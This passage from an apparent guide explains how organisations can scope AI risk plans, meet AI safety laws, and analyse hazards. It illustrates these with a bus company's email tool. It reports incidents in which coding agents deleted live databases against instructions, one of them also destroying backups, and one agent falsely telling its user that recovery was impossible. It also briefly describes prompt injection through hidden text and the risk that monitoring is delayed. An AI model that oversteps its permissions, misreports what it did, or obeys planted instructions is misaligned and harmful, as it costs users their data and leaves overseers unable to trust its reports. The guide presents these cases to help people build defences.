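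Californian and European frameworks overlap heavily, but a developer can't file the same text for both. CSIS notes that the EU also includes societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require mitigations, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

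| Law | Who must write | What | By when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | A published framework, which they must follow | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | A published framework | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
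| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same developers | A published framework, plus an independent audit | Enacted mid-2026; check the Act for the start of each duty | Enforcement close to California's |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Documented evaluations and mitigations; a framework if they sign the code | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
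| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers | Risk management system, quality management system, technical documentation | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 December 2027 | Set by each member state |
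| Colorado's 2026 law | Companies that use automated systems in important decisions | Notices and explanations, but no full plan | 1 January 2027 | Penalties under state consumer law |
| Texas AI governance act | Nobody | A recognised framework can support a defence | In force since 1 January 2026 | $200,000 per violation of the Act's bans |

### Two voluntary standards

An organisation with no legal duty to write a plan can still base one on a voluntary standard or framework, and customers may ask for this in a contract. The two best-known are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023.

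ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, which makes it a basis for an organisation-wide plan. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The standard uses the term "documented information" for whatever the organisation must have in writing, and an auditor will expect to see:

- the scope of the management system, an AI policy and measurable objectives
- the process for assessing and treating risks, and the results each time someone uses it
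- assessments of how AI systems could affect individuals and society
- a statement of applicability, which goes through the standard's list of 38 controls and justifies including or leaving out each one
- evidence of staff competence, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrections

The statement of applicability is the most useful item for a reviewer, because in it an organisation has to give a reason for what it has decided not to do. But the standard lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so two certified banks could accept very different rates of wrongly refused loans. A certificate also does not prove compliance with the AI Act, for which the EU has commissioned separate standards.

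NIST's framework is free, and NIST doesn't certify organisations against it. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and an inventory of AI systems. *Map* covers a system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect. *Measure* covers testing, and *Manage* covers which risks to treat and how to respond when something fails. Several of the recommendations involve writing down things that teams would often rather leave vague, including the organisation's risk tolerance, the residual risk to users, and any risks that the team can't or won't measure. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which is the document the Texas law names.

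The bus company could take those three items from NIST and ignore most of the rest. A hospital group with sixty AI systems is more likely to want the full ISO structure, because someone there has to keep track of them all.

### Whether federal law will override the states

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that overrides state AI safety laws, but the White House wants to remove many state AI laws, so a company may wonder whether to build a plan around them. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could displace a law like Colorado's original Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state laws.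 Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote its Act before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users. On 19 November Trahan proposed softening this to "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The bill's prospects now depend on the House, which Democrats will control from January. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the industry's continuing push for a single national set of rules.

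Developers have to comply with the state laws until Congress or a court changes that. Waiting would gain them little, because the FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to publish and follow a framework. The bill would change almost nothing for ordinary deployers.

### How much detail the law should demand

SB 53 specifies which subjects a developer must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about them. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. For example, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that better algorithms could let a developer reach the same capabilities with less computation and so fall below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

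Prescriptive bills have also fared badly in American politics. SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required a full shutdown capability, safety protocols before training began and annual outside audits, with fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS find that, across the states, the most demanding proposals failed and the ones that passed resembled what companies were already doing. This is evidence of what legislatures will accept, but little evidence of which kind of law makes models safer.

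If developers write their own safety rules and the state fines them for breaking those rules, they have a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break. A developer might write "We will conduct appropriate evaluations," which almost any conduct would satisfy, rather than a promise that a regulator can check, such as "We will not release a model if novices using it complete more than 30 percent of our biological weapons tasks."

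Singer, Bateman and colleagues say that one of the choices California must make early in carrying out SB 53 is how detailed frameworks should be. They support the law's "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while government checks their claims. This approach depends on detail because officials can't verify vague claims. They also expect the state to need stronger means of evaluation, and say that policymaking should not end with SB 53.

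King prefers to have outsiders judge the text. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its framework. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the framework was good enough. The obvious weakness is that the developer chooses its verifier. King expects competition to reward competent verifiers, but it could equally reward lenient ones, and then much would depend on whether the government was willing to withdraw licences. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that government do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms.

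The bill also leaves some details to regulations. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. An official can revise a regulation more easily than Congress can amend a statute, which partly answers Bailey's objection.

The European code suggests how a regulator could require detail without setting the numbers itself. Under the code, a developer must define its own tiers, justify them and say what it will do at each one. A regulator could go a little further and require every commitment to specify a test, a result that triggers action, and the person who must act. These requirements would not go out of date when the models changed. The results of California's injury prevention rule also support requirements that an inspector can check against what people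 do.

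## Describing the system and setting the scope

A frontier developer in California can take the subjects of its plan from the statute, but the bus company has to decide for itself what its plan covers. It does this on the first page, before listing any risks. If that page leaves out part of the system, nobody is likely to look for failures in that part.

### The first page

The first page should be short enough that a new clerk will read it. It should answer six questions:

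- What problem should the system solve?
- What does it do, in a sentence or two without the supplier's jargon?
- Who uses it, and whom does it affect?
- What data can it read, and what can it change or send?
- What do people do with its output?
- What does the plan leave out, and who deals with that instead?

The plan should list all the data the system can access, so its author has to ask IT for the actual permissions. Teams tend to list only the data they want the system to use. The email tool needs the fare table and the timetable, but if the supplier connected it to the whole customer service mailbox, it can also read a driver's complaint about a supervisor that somebody once forwarded there.

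Important data also needs a definition. Zunger gives the example of a loan analysis designed to use the average time an applicant has been continuously employed over the past five years. If it receives the average length of the applicant's jobs instead, it will badly misjudge a consultant who has never been out of work but takes six-month contracts.

Officially, a clerk reads the system's draft and sends it. Someone who spends an afternoon with the clerks might find that they also paste refund explanations into text messages, and that the complaints team quotes old replies as company policy. A wrong draft can then mislead people who never wrote to the company.

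### Why the description includes people

A company that buys its AI may make the mistake of describing only the product, especially if the supplier's brochure already describes it. In a post summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Jeffrey Snover, a fellow there, argues that people who talk about "AI safety" make the same mistake more generally, by treating AI as a system when it is a component of one.

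Suppose fares go up on 2 January, and the pricing team updates the website but forgets the table that the email tool reads. The tool accurately copies last year's fares into its draft, and the clerk checks the draft against the same table and approves it. No test of the model would find this failure, and the supplier could not have known about it. The pricing team caused it, but has never used the tool and may not know that it exists.

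To find such teams, the plan's author can follow one email from the customer to the payment and note each point where information is passed on. Zunger warns that misinterpretation is likely wherever information passes between teams or from a machine to a person. A reasonable place to end the description is the last point at which the company could still notice and correct a mistake, which for a refund is some time after the money arrives.

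### Taking an inventory

An organisation needs an inventory, which is a list of all the ways it uses AI, before it can decide which uses require a plan. Everybody at the bus company knows about the email tool because it had a launch meeting. They may not notice when a supplier adds a summarising feature to software the company already owns, or when a scheduler opens a free chatbot account to sort out the holiday rota.

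Invoices and expense claims will reveal most of the paid tools. IT can check which AI services staff sign in to from work computers, and whoever manages each software contract can ask the supplier which features use AI. These checks will miss a chatbot on somebody's own phone, so the manager also has to ask staff. People will answer more honestly if the manager first promises that nobody will get into trouble for what they report. "Which jobs do you use AI for?" is also a better question than "Do you use any unapproved AI?", because it is safer for staff to answer no to the second.

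The scheduler might reply that she has been pasting drivers' sickness records into the chatbot. The company has to stop this at once, but it also learns from her answer that the rota takes hours. Unless it finds her an approved way to do the rota, she may well go back to the chatbot.

The inventory should have one line for each use, even when several uses involve the same product. For example, someone in marketing may ask the scheduler's chatbot for poster slogans, which carries almost none of the risk of using it for scheduling. Each line should give the use, the person responsible, the data that goes in, what the AI can change or send, and the kind of plan that covers the use. Somebody should review the inventory every few months and whenever the company buys or renews software.

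### A full plan, a short one or none

Most uses in the inventory won't need a plan. Whether one does depends mainly on how badly a mistake could hurt someone and whether anyone would catch it in time to correct it.

| Length | When to choose it | Example at the bus company |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, only a line in the inventory | A mistake would waste a few minutes, a person sees all the output, and no confidential data goes in | Slogans for posters |
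| A page or two | A mistake could cost money or cause embarrassment, but the company would notice and could correct it | Drafts of customer emails |
| A full plan | A mistake could injure someone or affect their job, credit or access to a service; the AI acts in ways nobody can reverse; or the law requires a written assessment | A tool that decides which buses have their brakes inspected first |

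Some uses fit more than one row. If a team uses AI to draft a drivers' rota from health records, it can easily fix mistakes in the rota, but it can't take back records it has sent to an outside company. In such cases the team should choose the longer plan, or redesign the use so that the shorter one is enough, for example by giving the AI only the dates when each driver is available.

A short plan should also state the facts that justify keeping it short. Under METR's pre-frontier template, a developer may rely on tests that take little effort while its models score below set levels on general benchmarks and on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and while it has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data. If any of this stops being true, the fuller measures take effect immediately. The bus company could write, "This short plan applies while a clerk approves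 every email and the tool cannot issue refunds."

### What brings a system back into scope

Systems change after approval, often because of somebody who has never read the plan. The plan should therefore list the events that require its owner to look at the system again:

- a new model version, including one that the supplier installs without asking
- a new tool or permission, such as the ability to send emails
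- new users, such as an evening team that missed the training
- new data, such as a revised fare table or customers' travel histories
- a new use for the same tool
- an incident

Frontier developers use similar triggers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a longer template for those companies, includes a light evaluation before a developer gives a model to new teams, gives it new tools or lets it run significant internal operations. It also includes tests after each phase of later training and each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risk might no longer hold, and a deployer could do the same in one sentence.

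A trigger does not always require a full review. When the January fares arrive, a clerk can update the expected answers for the 200 test emails and rerun the refund emails in a morning. If the drafts are right, the manager notes the date and carries on.

The team should compare the changed system with the version it last assessed in full. If it compares each update only with the previous one, ten updates could each look harmless but together produce a system that nobody has approved. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the comparison with the last fully assessed version to decide whether a new version of a model needs another full capability assessment.

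New model versions are the hardest trigger for a deployer to notice. The bus company should ask for advance notice in its contract, and rerun a few tests each month in case the notice never comes.

### Templates

Several organisations offer something to start from, but METR wrote its two templates for companies that train models.

| Document | Approximate length | Intended user | What it contains |
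|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pre-frontier template | 3,000 words | Developers whose models are well behind the leaders | A draft policy with blanks for test scores, names and committees |
| METR's longer example | 14,000 words | Frontier developers subject to European and Californian rules | Sample text for every part of a framework, with placeholders |
| Canada's toolkit | 4,000 words | Deployers with fewer than 250 employees | Advice and a guide to other resources, with no form to fill in |

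METR's *Published company policies* describes both of its templates as illustrative and not as recommendations. The November 2025 version of the longer one added a section on internal use, and in it METR says it does not believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer that only fills in the blanks will have the right headings but will still have to work out which safeguards are enough.

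The shorter template is out of date because its reference scores come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o. A small developer that sets its limits below those scores may find that its first model already exceeds the limits, and might then want to raise them to stay under the lighter rules. But being behind the leading models of late 2026 is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless than being behind those of early 2024, because the leading models have become far more capable.

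The Canadian document is the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from ISED, the federal industry department. It grew out of a G7 workshop where participants said that small firms often lack the expertise to turn general principles into practice. The most useful sources it cites for a plan's first page are an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems by context, human involvement, function and risk, and a Canadian standard for organisations with fewer than 500 employees.

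The bus company would probably do better with Microsoft's seven points, plus a line on who decides and another on testing. A team that wants a more detailed example could try *Building Safer Technology* (2027), a safety engineering handbook whose appendices include a six-page plan template and an eight-page sample plan for AI-assisted bank loans.

### How frontier frameworks draw their scope

Frontier developers define the scope of their plans by some mix of computing power, capability and deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its scope from the law, so it relies largely on the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy for a developer to check, but it is a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on biological data might fall below the legal threshold and still need special precautions, as METR notes in its pre-frontier template. OpenAI's separate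 Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal thresholds.

Google bases its framework on capabilities, which are closer to the danger itself, but it has to test a model to find out which rules apply. Whether a model has been deployed is easier to establish. For example, Anthropic's Risk Reports, the regular assessments it publishes under its policy, cover every model it has released to the public.

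A plan that covered only released models would miss the period when developers use their best models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues) points out that this period lasts weeks or months. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

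The frameworks of the four largest American developers now all cover some internal use, but they differ in how much. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the broadest wording. It applies to the development, deployment and use of frontier models, and Meta promises to assess regularly whether its own use of them could contribute to a catastrophe.

Anthropic includes an internal model if its risks from serious misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) or from automated research could significantly exceed those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this covers models that do large-scale research fully autonomously. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model meets the test, so staff may already be using the model when the analysis appears. Hacking ability like Mythos Preview's would not by itself start the 30-day period.

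Google's framework separates misuse by people from the risks of misaligned models and automated AI research. If a model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability, the framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, although the rules on protecting the model from theft still apply. For misalignment and automated research, safeguards must also be adequate before any "high-risk internal deployment". Google DeepMind (2025) had already extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities.

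OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the narrowest wording of the four. Its risk process covers internal use only "in some cases", which OpenAI doesn't specify, and only for risks from a model getting round the mechanisms that oversee it. If an employee used an unreleased model to write malicious software, OpenAI would have to rely instead on its security rules or its Preparedness Framework.

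Maheshwari and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report, with an argument for safety, whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They want this because employees can connect a model to the code and data the company uses to build its next one, and few outside customers could give it a comparable opportunity to do damage. There are also reasons to regulate internal use more lightly, since the company knows who the users are and safety researchers often need a model without its usual restrictions.

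An ordinary deployer's plan has a similar gap if it covers the system only from launch. At the bus company, clerks were already sending replies to real customers during the trial.

### When the scope is too narrow

A small change of wording can put a risk outside a plan's scope without reducing the risk itself. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on stealing a model. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

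The bus company's plan excludes letters about injuries, which is sensible because a cheerful automated reply to an injured customer would be awful. But customers may mention an injury in a letter about something else. Suppose a man asks for a refund because his bus was late, and mentions in the last line that his mother fell when it braked. The tool drafts a good answer about the refund, a busy clerk sends it, and nobody tells the claims manager about the fall. The plan's author never considered this failure because injuries were out of scope.

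Now suppose the company's first draft of its scope was this:

> This plan covers the responsible use of AI in customer communications.

Two readers could disagree about whether this includes the chatbot on the website, the payments desk or the trial. The company could replace it with:

> This plan covers the tool that drafts replies to emails about refunds and timetables, and it applies during trials too. It covers each email from its arrival until the customer has the right answer and any money due, including the fare table, the clerks' checks and the payments desk. The tool may not answer emails that mention an injury, so the clerk reads the customer's whole email before opening the draft and sends any email that mentions one to the claims manager. The website chatbot has its own plan, which the web manager owns. The tool cannot send emails or issue refunds. The office manager reviews this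 plan before anyone lets the tool do either, connects it to new data or gives it to another team. The office manager also reviews the plan as soon as the company learns of a new model version.

The new version is much longer, but a clerk can follow it and a reviewer can check it. It names someone to deal with each thing it excludes. The rule about injuries is the part most likely to fail on a busy day, so the test emails should include a few that mention a fall only in the last sentence.

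## Identifying risks and deciding how much to accept

Once the team has agreed what the plan covers, it can list what might go wrong. Brainstorming from a checklist takes an hour, going through the process step by step takes an afternoon, and a formal hazard analysis takes a day or more for each part of a system. The two quicker methods are enough for the bus company's email tool, but an AI agent that can alter or delete records warrants the formal analysis as well.

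### Brainstorming from a checklist

Without a checklist, people in a meeting mostly name failures of the AI model, because those are the ones they have read about. *Building Safer Technology* has 18 pages of checklists that can prompt them to think of other risks. For a shorter list, a team could borrow the headings in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which sorts failures by whether they begin with data, models, tools, people and organisations, attackers or governance. The "tools" heading might remind someone from IT at the bus company that the timetable feed goes down every Sunday night.

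Everyone in a brainstorming session should write their own list of risks before anyone speaks. Otherwise, the discussion is likely to centre on the manager's first idea. Brainstorming is a good way to collect risks that people have already half noticed, but not to find parts of the system they have forgotten to think about.

### Five kinds of error

A more systematic method is to go through each step where a person or an AI analyses, recommends or decides something, and ask how it could go wrong. Zunger lists five kinds of error that can happen at any of these steps. The table applies them to the email tool and to the clerk who checks its drafts.

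| Kind of error | In the tool's draft | In the clerk's check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input | The fare table is last year's | The clerk checks the draft against the same table |
| Misread data | The tool takes the date of purchase for the date of travel | The clerk thinks a green tick means "facts checked" when it means "spelling checked" |
| Invented content | The draft mentions a 9.40 bus that doesn't exist | The clerk adds a discount that ended in spring |
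| Omission | The draft leaves out the deadline for claiming a refund | The clerk misses an injury in the customer's last line |
| Unexpected preferences | The tool makes better offers to angrier customers | The clerk approves short drafts first, so long complaints wait until Friday |

Unexpected preferences are the hardest to notice, because each email may look reasonable on its own. To spot one, the company would have to compare a few dozen replies to angry and polite customers who made similar claims. Zunger recommends logging decisions and watching for such patterns.

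A process with six steps produces thirty questions, and most of the answers are uninteresting. The effort is worthwhile when information passes between several people, as it does in most offices. But a team that examines one step at a time can miss failures that happen even when every step works as designed.

### Formal hazard analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. A team lists everything a system or process has to do, how each function could fail, what the effect would be, what might cause the failure and how they would detect it. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. They deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

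System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people consider unacceptable. The analyst draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they get. For every control action, such as approving a change, the analyst asks what would happen if someone failed to take it, took it wrongly or took it at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst works out how each of those could happen. STPA can therefore find dangers in a system even when nothing has broken.

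Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried both methods on AI image generators. For the process a developer uses to filter training data, FMEA identified 22 failure modes and STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. Both showed that a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also remove new English words. Only STPA showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might send them to the engineers too late, because the FMEA covered the filtering steps but not the interactions between teams. Since the same person did both analyses, the comparison was not independent.

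The difference matters more for AI agents, which combine several tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an office assistant that can read and change a calendar and send emails. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to a colleague. Each tool has worked properly, so a list of broken parts would not include this failure.

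Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, and the colleagues value prompt notice of changes. They turn each value into a possible loss, each loss into a requirement, and each requirement into one of four kinds of rule:

- **Block:** private details may not go into an email to someone who isn't entitled to see them.
- **Require:** everyone invited must get an email after a change.
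- **Allow:** the agent may send that first email without asking.
- **Confirm:** the user must approve the inclusion of anything private.

Separate software enforces the rules, so they don't depend on the agent following instructions. The confirmation rule covers few cases because people who see too many requests stop reading them. So far Doshi and colleagues have checked their rules only in a mathematical model of the system, where leaks occurred only without the rules.

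Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods to study a coding agent inside an imaginary frontier developer reconstructed from public documents. They found that a correct intervention can fail because it comes too late. For example, public documents describe monitoring with a 30-minute delay, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. The documents also named somebody who could widen an agent's deployment but nobody who could narrow it, though real companies may have such a person without mentioning it.

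Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. A team should therefore keep the diagram with the results, so that a reviewer can dispute it. Software may reduce the labour. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) lists every combination of controller, action and type of error, a language model fills in the entries, and an engineer judges them. An engineer with two hundred plausible entries to judge may, however, start approving them without checking them carefully.

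### Misuse, over-reliance and surprises

All three methods tend to identify accidental failures, so the team should also ask who would gain by making the system fail. A customer might discover that the word "solicitor" gets more generous replies from the email tool, and post this on a forum. Another might use white text at the bottom of an email to hide an instruction to promise a refund. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outsider as an instruction. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. Zunger wants teams to consider confused users as well as hostile ones. A customer who pastes an old company email into a new complaint could accidentally cause the same failure.

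Over-reliance means trusting the system more than its performance justifies. The team can look for it by asking what each person who reads the output would do if it were wrong, and whether they have another way to discover the error. For example, a clerk can check the refund in a draft if the ticket is also on screen, but otherwise has to trust the draft.

Checklists miss risks that nobody has thought of yet. One way to look for these is to start with the worst things that could happen to customers, staff or the company, and work backwards to any part the AI might play. Another is open-ended red-teaming, in which someone tries to make the system fail in any way they can. The bus company could give a friend of the office manager an afternoon with the tool and no list of known problems. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the testers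 had little time or access. Staff should also record odd but harmless outputs, because these may be the first sign of a new kind of failure.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers mostly limit their search for risks to categories they have named in advance. To cover risks the search misses, a plan needs mitigations that work regardless of the cause, such as an off switch and a way to undo the system's actions.

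### A coding agent and a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose product builds software from requests in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval.

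The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the system back wouldn't restore the data. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's answer if he had known what he had since learned.

The agent also generated an explanation saying that it had "panicked". Anyone writing a plan should give this little weight, because a model's account of its own behaviour is more generated text and may have no connection with the cause. The useful facts are that the agent had permission to delete live data and that an instruction was the only safeguard.

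Suppose the bus company's web manager wants to use a similar agent on the website that sells season tickets, with write access to the live list of 9,000 pass holders. The manager might begin with four failures:

| Failure | Harm | Mitigation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes live records | Passes stop working, and staff spend weeks rebuilding the list | The agent can change only a separate copy | A bad change to the copy reaches the live database when the manager publishes it |
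| It deletes the backups too | The company can't rebuild the list | Nightly backups in an account the agent can't enter | The loss of up to a day's sales |
| It gives a false report of the damage | The manager abandons a recovery that would have worked | The manager checks the database and the supplier's instructions | Someone in a panic skips the check |
| It puts passengers' details somewhere public | Passengers lose their privacy | The copy contains invented passengers | Real details turn up in an error log |

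Replit made the first of these changes itself. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database. But when a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks for approval, but a user who renames a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename will still lose the data in it. This is an improvement, but the risk now lies in a person's approval instead of the agent's action, and the plan should record that.

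The agent can also read live data through a read-only copy in most apps. A company that worries only about deletion might overlook this, but access to passengers' home addresses can cause harm even if nothing is deleted.

The row about backups comes from a later case. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command destroyed the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Backups are a weak mitigation if whatever deletes the data can delete them too. A monitor with a 30-minute delay would have been too slow to help. An article in the AI Incident Database (2026) describes a happy ending for PocketOS, with help from the infrastructure provider, but a plan shouldn't count on such help.

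### Scoring risks and how scores mislead

A team with thirty failures on its list has to decide which to deal with first. The usual tool is a risk matrix, which ranks risks by severity and likelihood. The web manager might score each risk from 1 to 5 on both and multiply the two scores. A severity of 1 means a loss of about $100, and each further point multiplies the loss by ten, so 5 means about $1 million. A likelihood of 1 means once in twenty years, and 5 means every week.

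Permanently losing the list of pass holders scores 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, while a broken page layout that wastes an hour of somebody's time scores 1 for severity and 5 for likelihood. Multiplying gives both risks a score of 5, even though the lost list costs an average of $50,000 a year and the layout problem costs about $5,200. The scores match because the scale adds one point each time the loss grows tenfold.

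Even the averages are misleading. The lost list costs an average of $50,000 a year, but the company would actually pay nothing in most years and $1 million in the year it lost the list. If it has $300,000 in the bank, it won't survive that year, whereas it can absorb the cost of broken layouts indefinitely.

FMEA's third score, for detection, can make this worse. Everybody would notice a missing database within minutes, so a careless analyst might give it the best possible score, 1. With 10 for severity and 2 for likelihood, its priority number is 20. Spelling mistakes on the help page, with 2 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 4 for detection, get 40 and go to the top of the list. The analyst should have asked whether anyone would notice in time to prevent the harm.

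Scores are still useful for putting a long list of risks in rough order and for exposing disagreement. People should score each risk separately, so that if the web manager gives a deletion 1 for likelihood and IT gives it 4, they find out and can discuss why. The scale should use units such as dollars and years, because "unlikely" can mean once a month to one person and once in a career to another. The team should discuss every risk with the highest severity, whatever its total score. Scoring again after the mitigations shows what each one achieves. For example, removing write access makes a deletion less likely, and separate backups make it less severe.

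### Stating a risk tolerance

A risk tolerance of "we accept only low risks" is of little use, because people who want to launch can call almost any risk low. Stelling and colleagues define tolerance by the probability and severity of harm. They argue that a company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one through its choice of mitigations, but that outsiders can't easily examine it.

The bus company could write:

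> We accept that one false refund promise a week may reach a customer, provided we honour it. We accept losing up to a day of season-ticket sales, no more than once in five years. We do not accept any arrangement that lets one person or program destroy both the live data and the backups.

The rule about backups is probably the most useful of the three because IT can check it by looking at the permissions, without estimating how often agents delete things. The refund rule includes a promise to pay because a company has less right to accept the risk of losses for its customers than for itself.

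To apply a risk tolerance, a company pairs a measure of the risk with the strength of safeguard it requires. Risk managers call these a key risk indicator and a key control indicator. Suppose the tool drafts 500 refund emails a week. The company's launch limit is two false promises in 200 test emails, or 1 percent, which would mean five false promises a week. To let only one of those through, clerks must catch four out of five.

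| False promises in drafts | Number per week | Share clerks must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 80% |
| 2.5% | 12.5 | 92% |
| 5% | 25 | 96% |

This gives the manager a better answer in June, when five of the 200 test emails, or 2.5 percent, fail. The launch would stay within the company's tolerance only if the clerks caught at least 92 percent of the mistakes. If nobody can show that they do, the manager has to improve the tool, add another check or keep refunds out of the tool. Stelling and colleagues want frontier developers to make the same kind of commitment, and to pause development or deployment when their safeguards are weaker than required.

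### Capability tiers and catastrophe

Frontier developers can't count catastrophes as the bus company counts bad drafts, so they measure what a model can do and use that as a sign of the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts capabilities into tiers, of which these are two sets:

| Tier | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods |
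| 2 | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Helps experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the whole production cycle without a person | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |

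OpenAI treats the result of a capability test as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It also leaves a safety margin, and has treated models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. If the residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further mitigations.

OpenAI doesn't specify how strong those mitigations must be at each tier, and adjusts them to the model and how it is released. Other frameworks have tied the response more closely to the tier. In the 2025 versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta would not release a model at its "high" level and would stop development at "critical". Google DeepMind paired capability levels with levels of security against theft, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. A framework could also set a numerical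 requirement for a tier, such as that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get round a model's refusals succeed once it reaches tier 2.

Developers also have to say which harms are large enough to count. OpenAI has published two definitions of severe harm. One framework uses much the same figures as Californian law, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework, as assessed by Stelling and colleagues, set the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI's framework, which they also assessed, set it at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion.

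The definition also covers only a single incident, so a model that contributed to one death in each of 60 unconnected incidents would not meet it. All these figures describe severity, not likelihood. A developer that promises to prevent catastrophes has not said what chance of causing one it would accept when releasing a model, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

Some developers instead look at marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the danger from models and other technology already available. This is reasonable when people could get the same help from a web search. But if each developer accepts a small increase over the risk from its rivals' released models, the total risk can grow large without any developer exceeding its tolerance.

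### Why the probabilities are hard to defend

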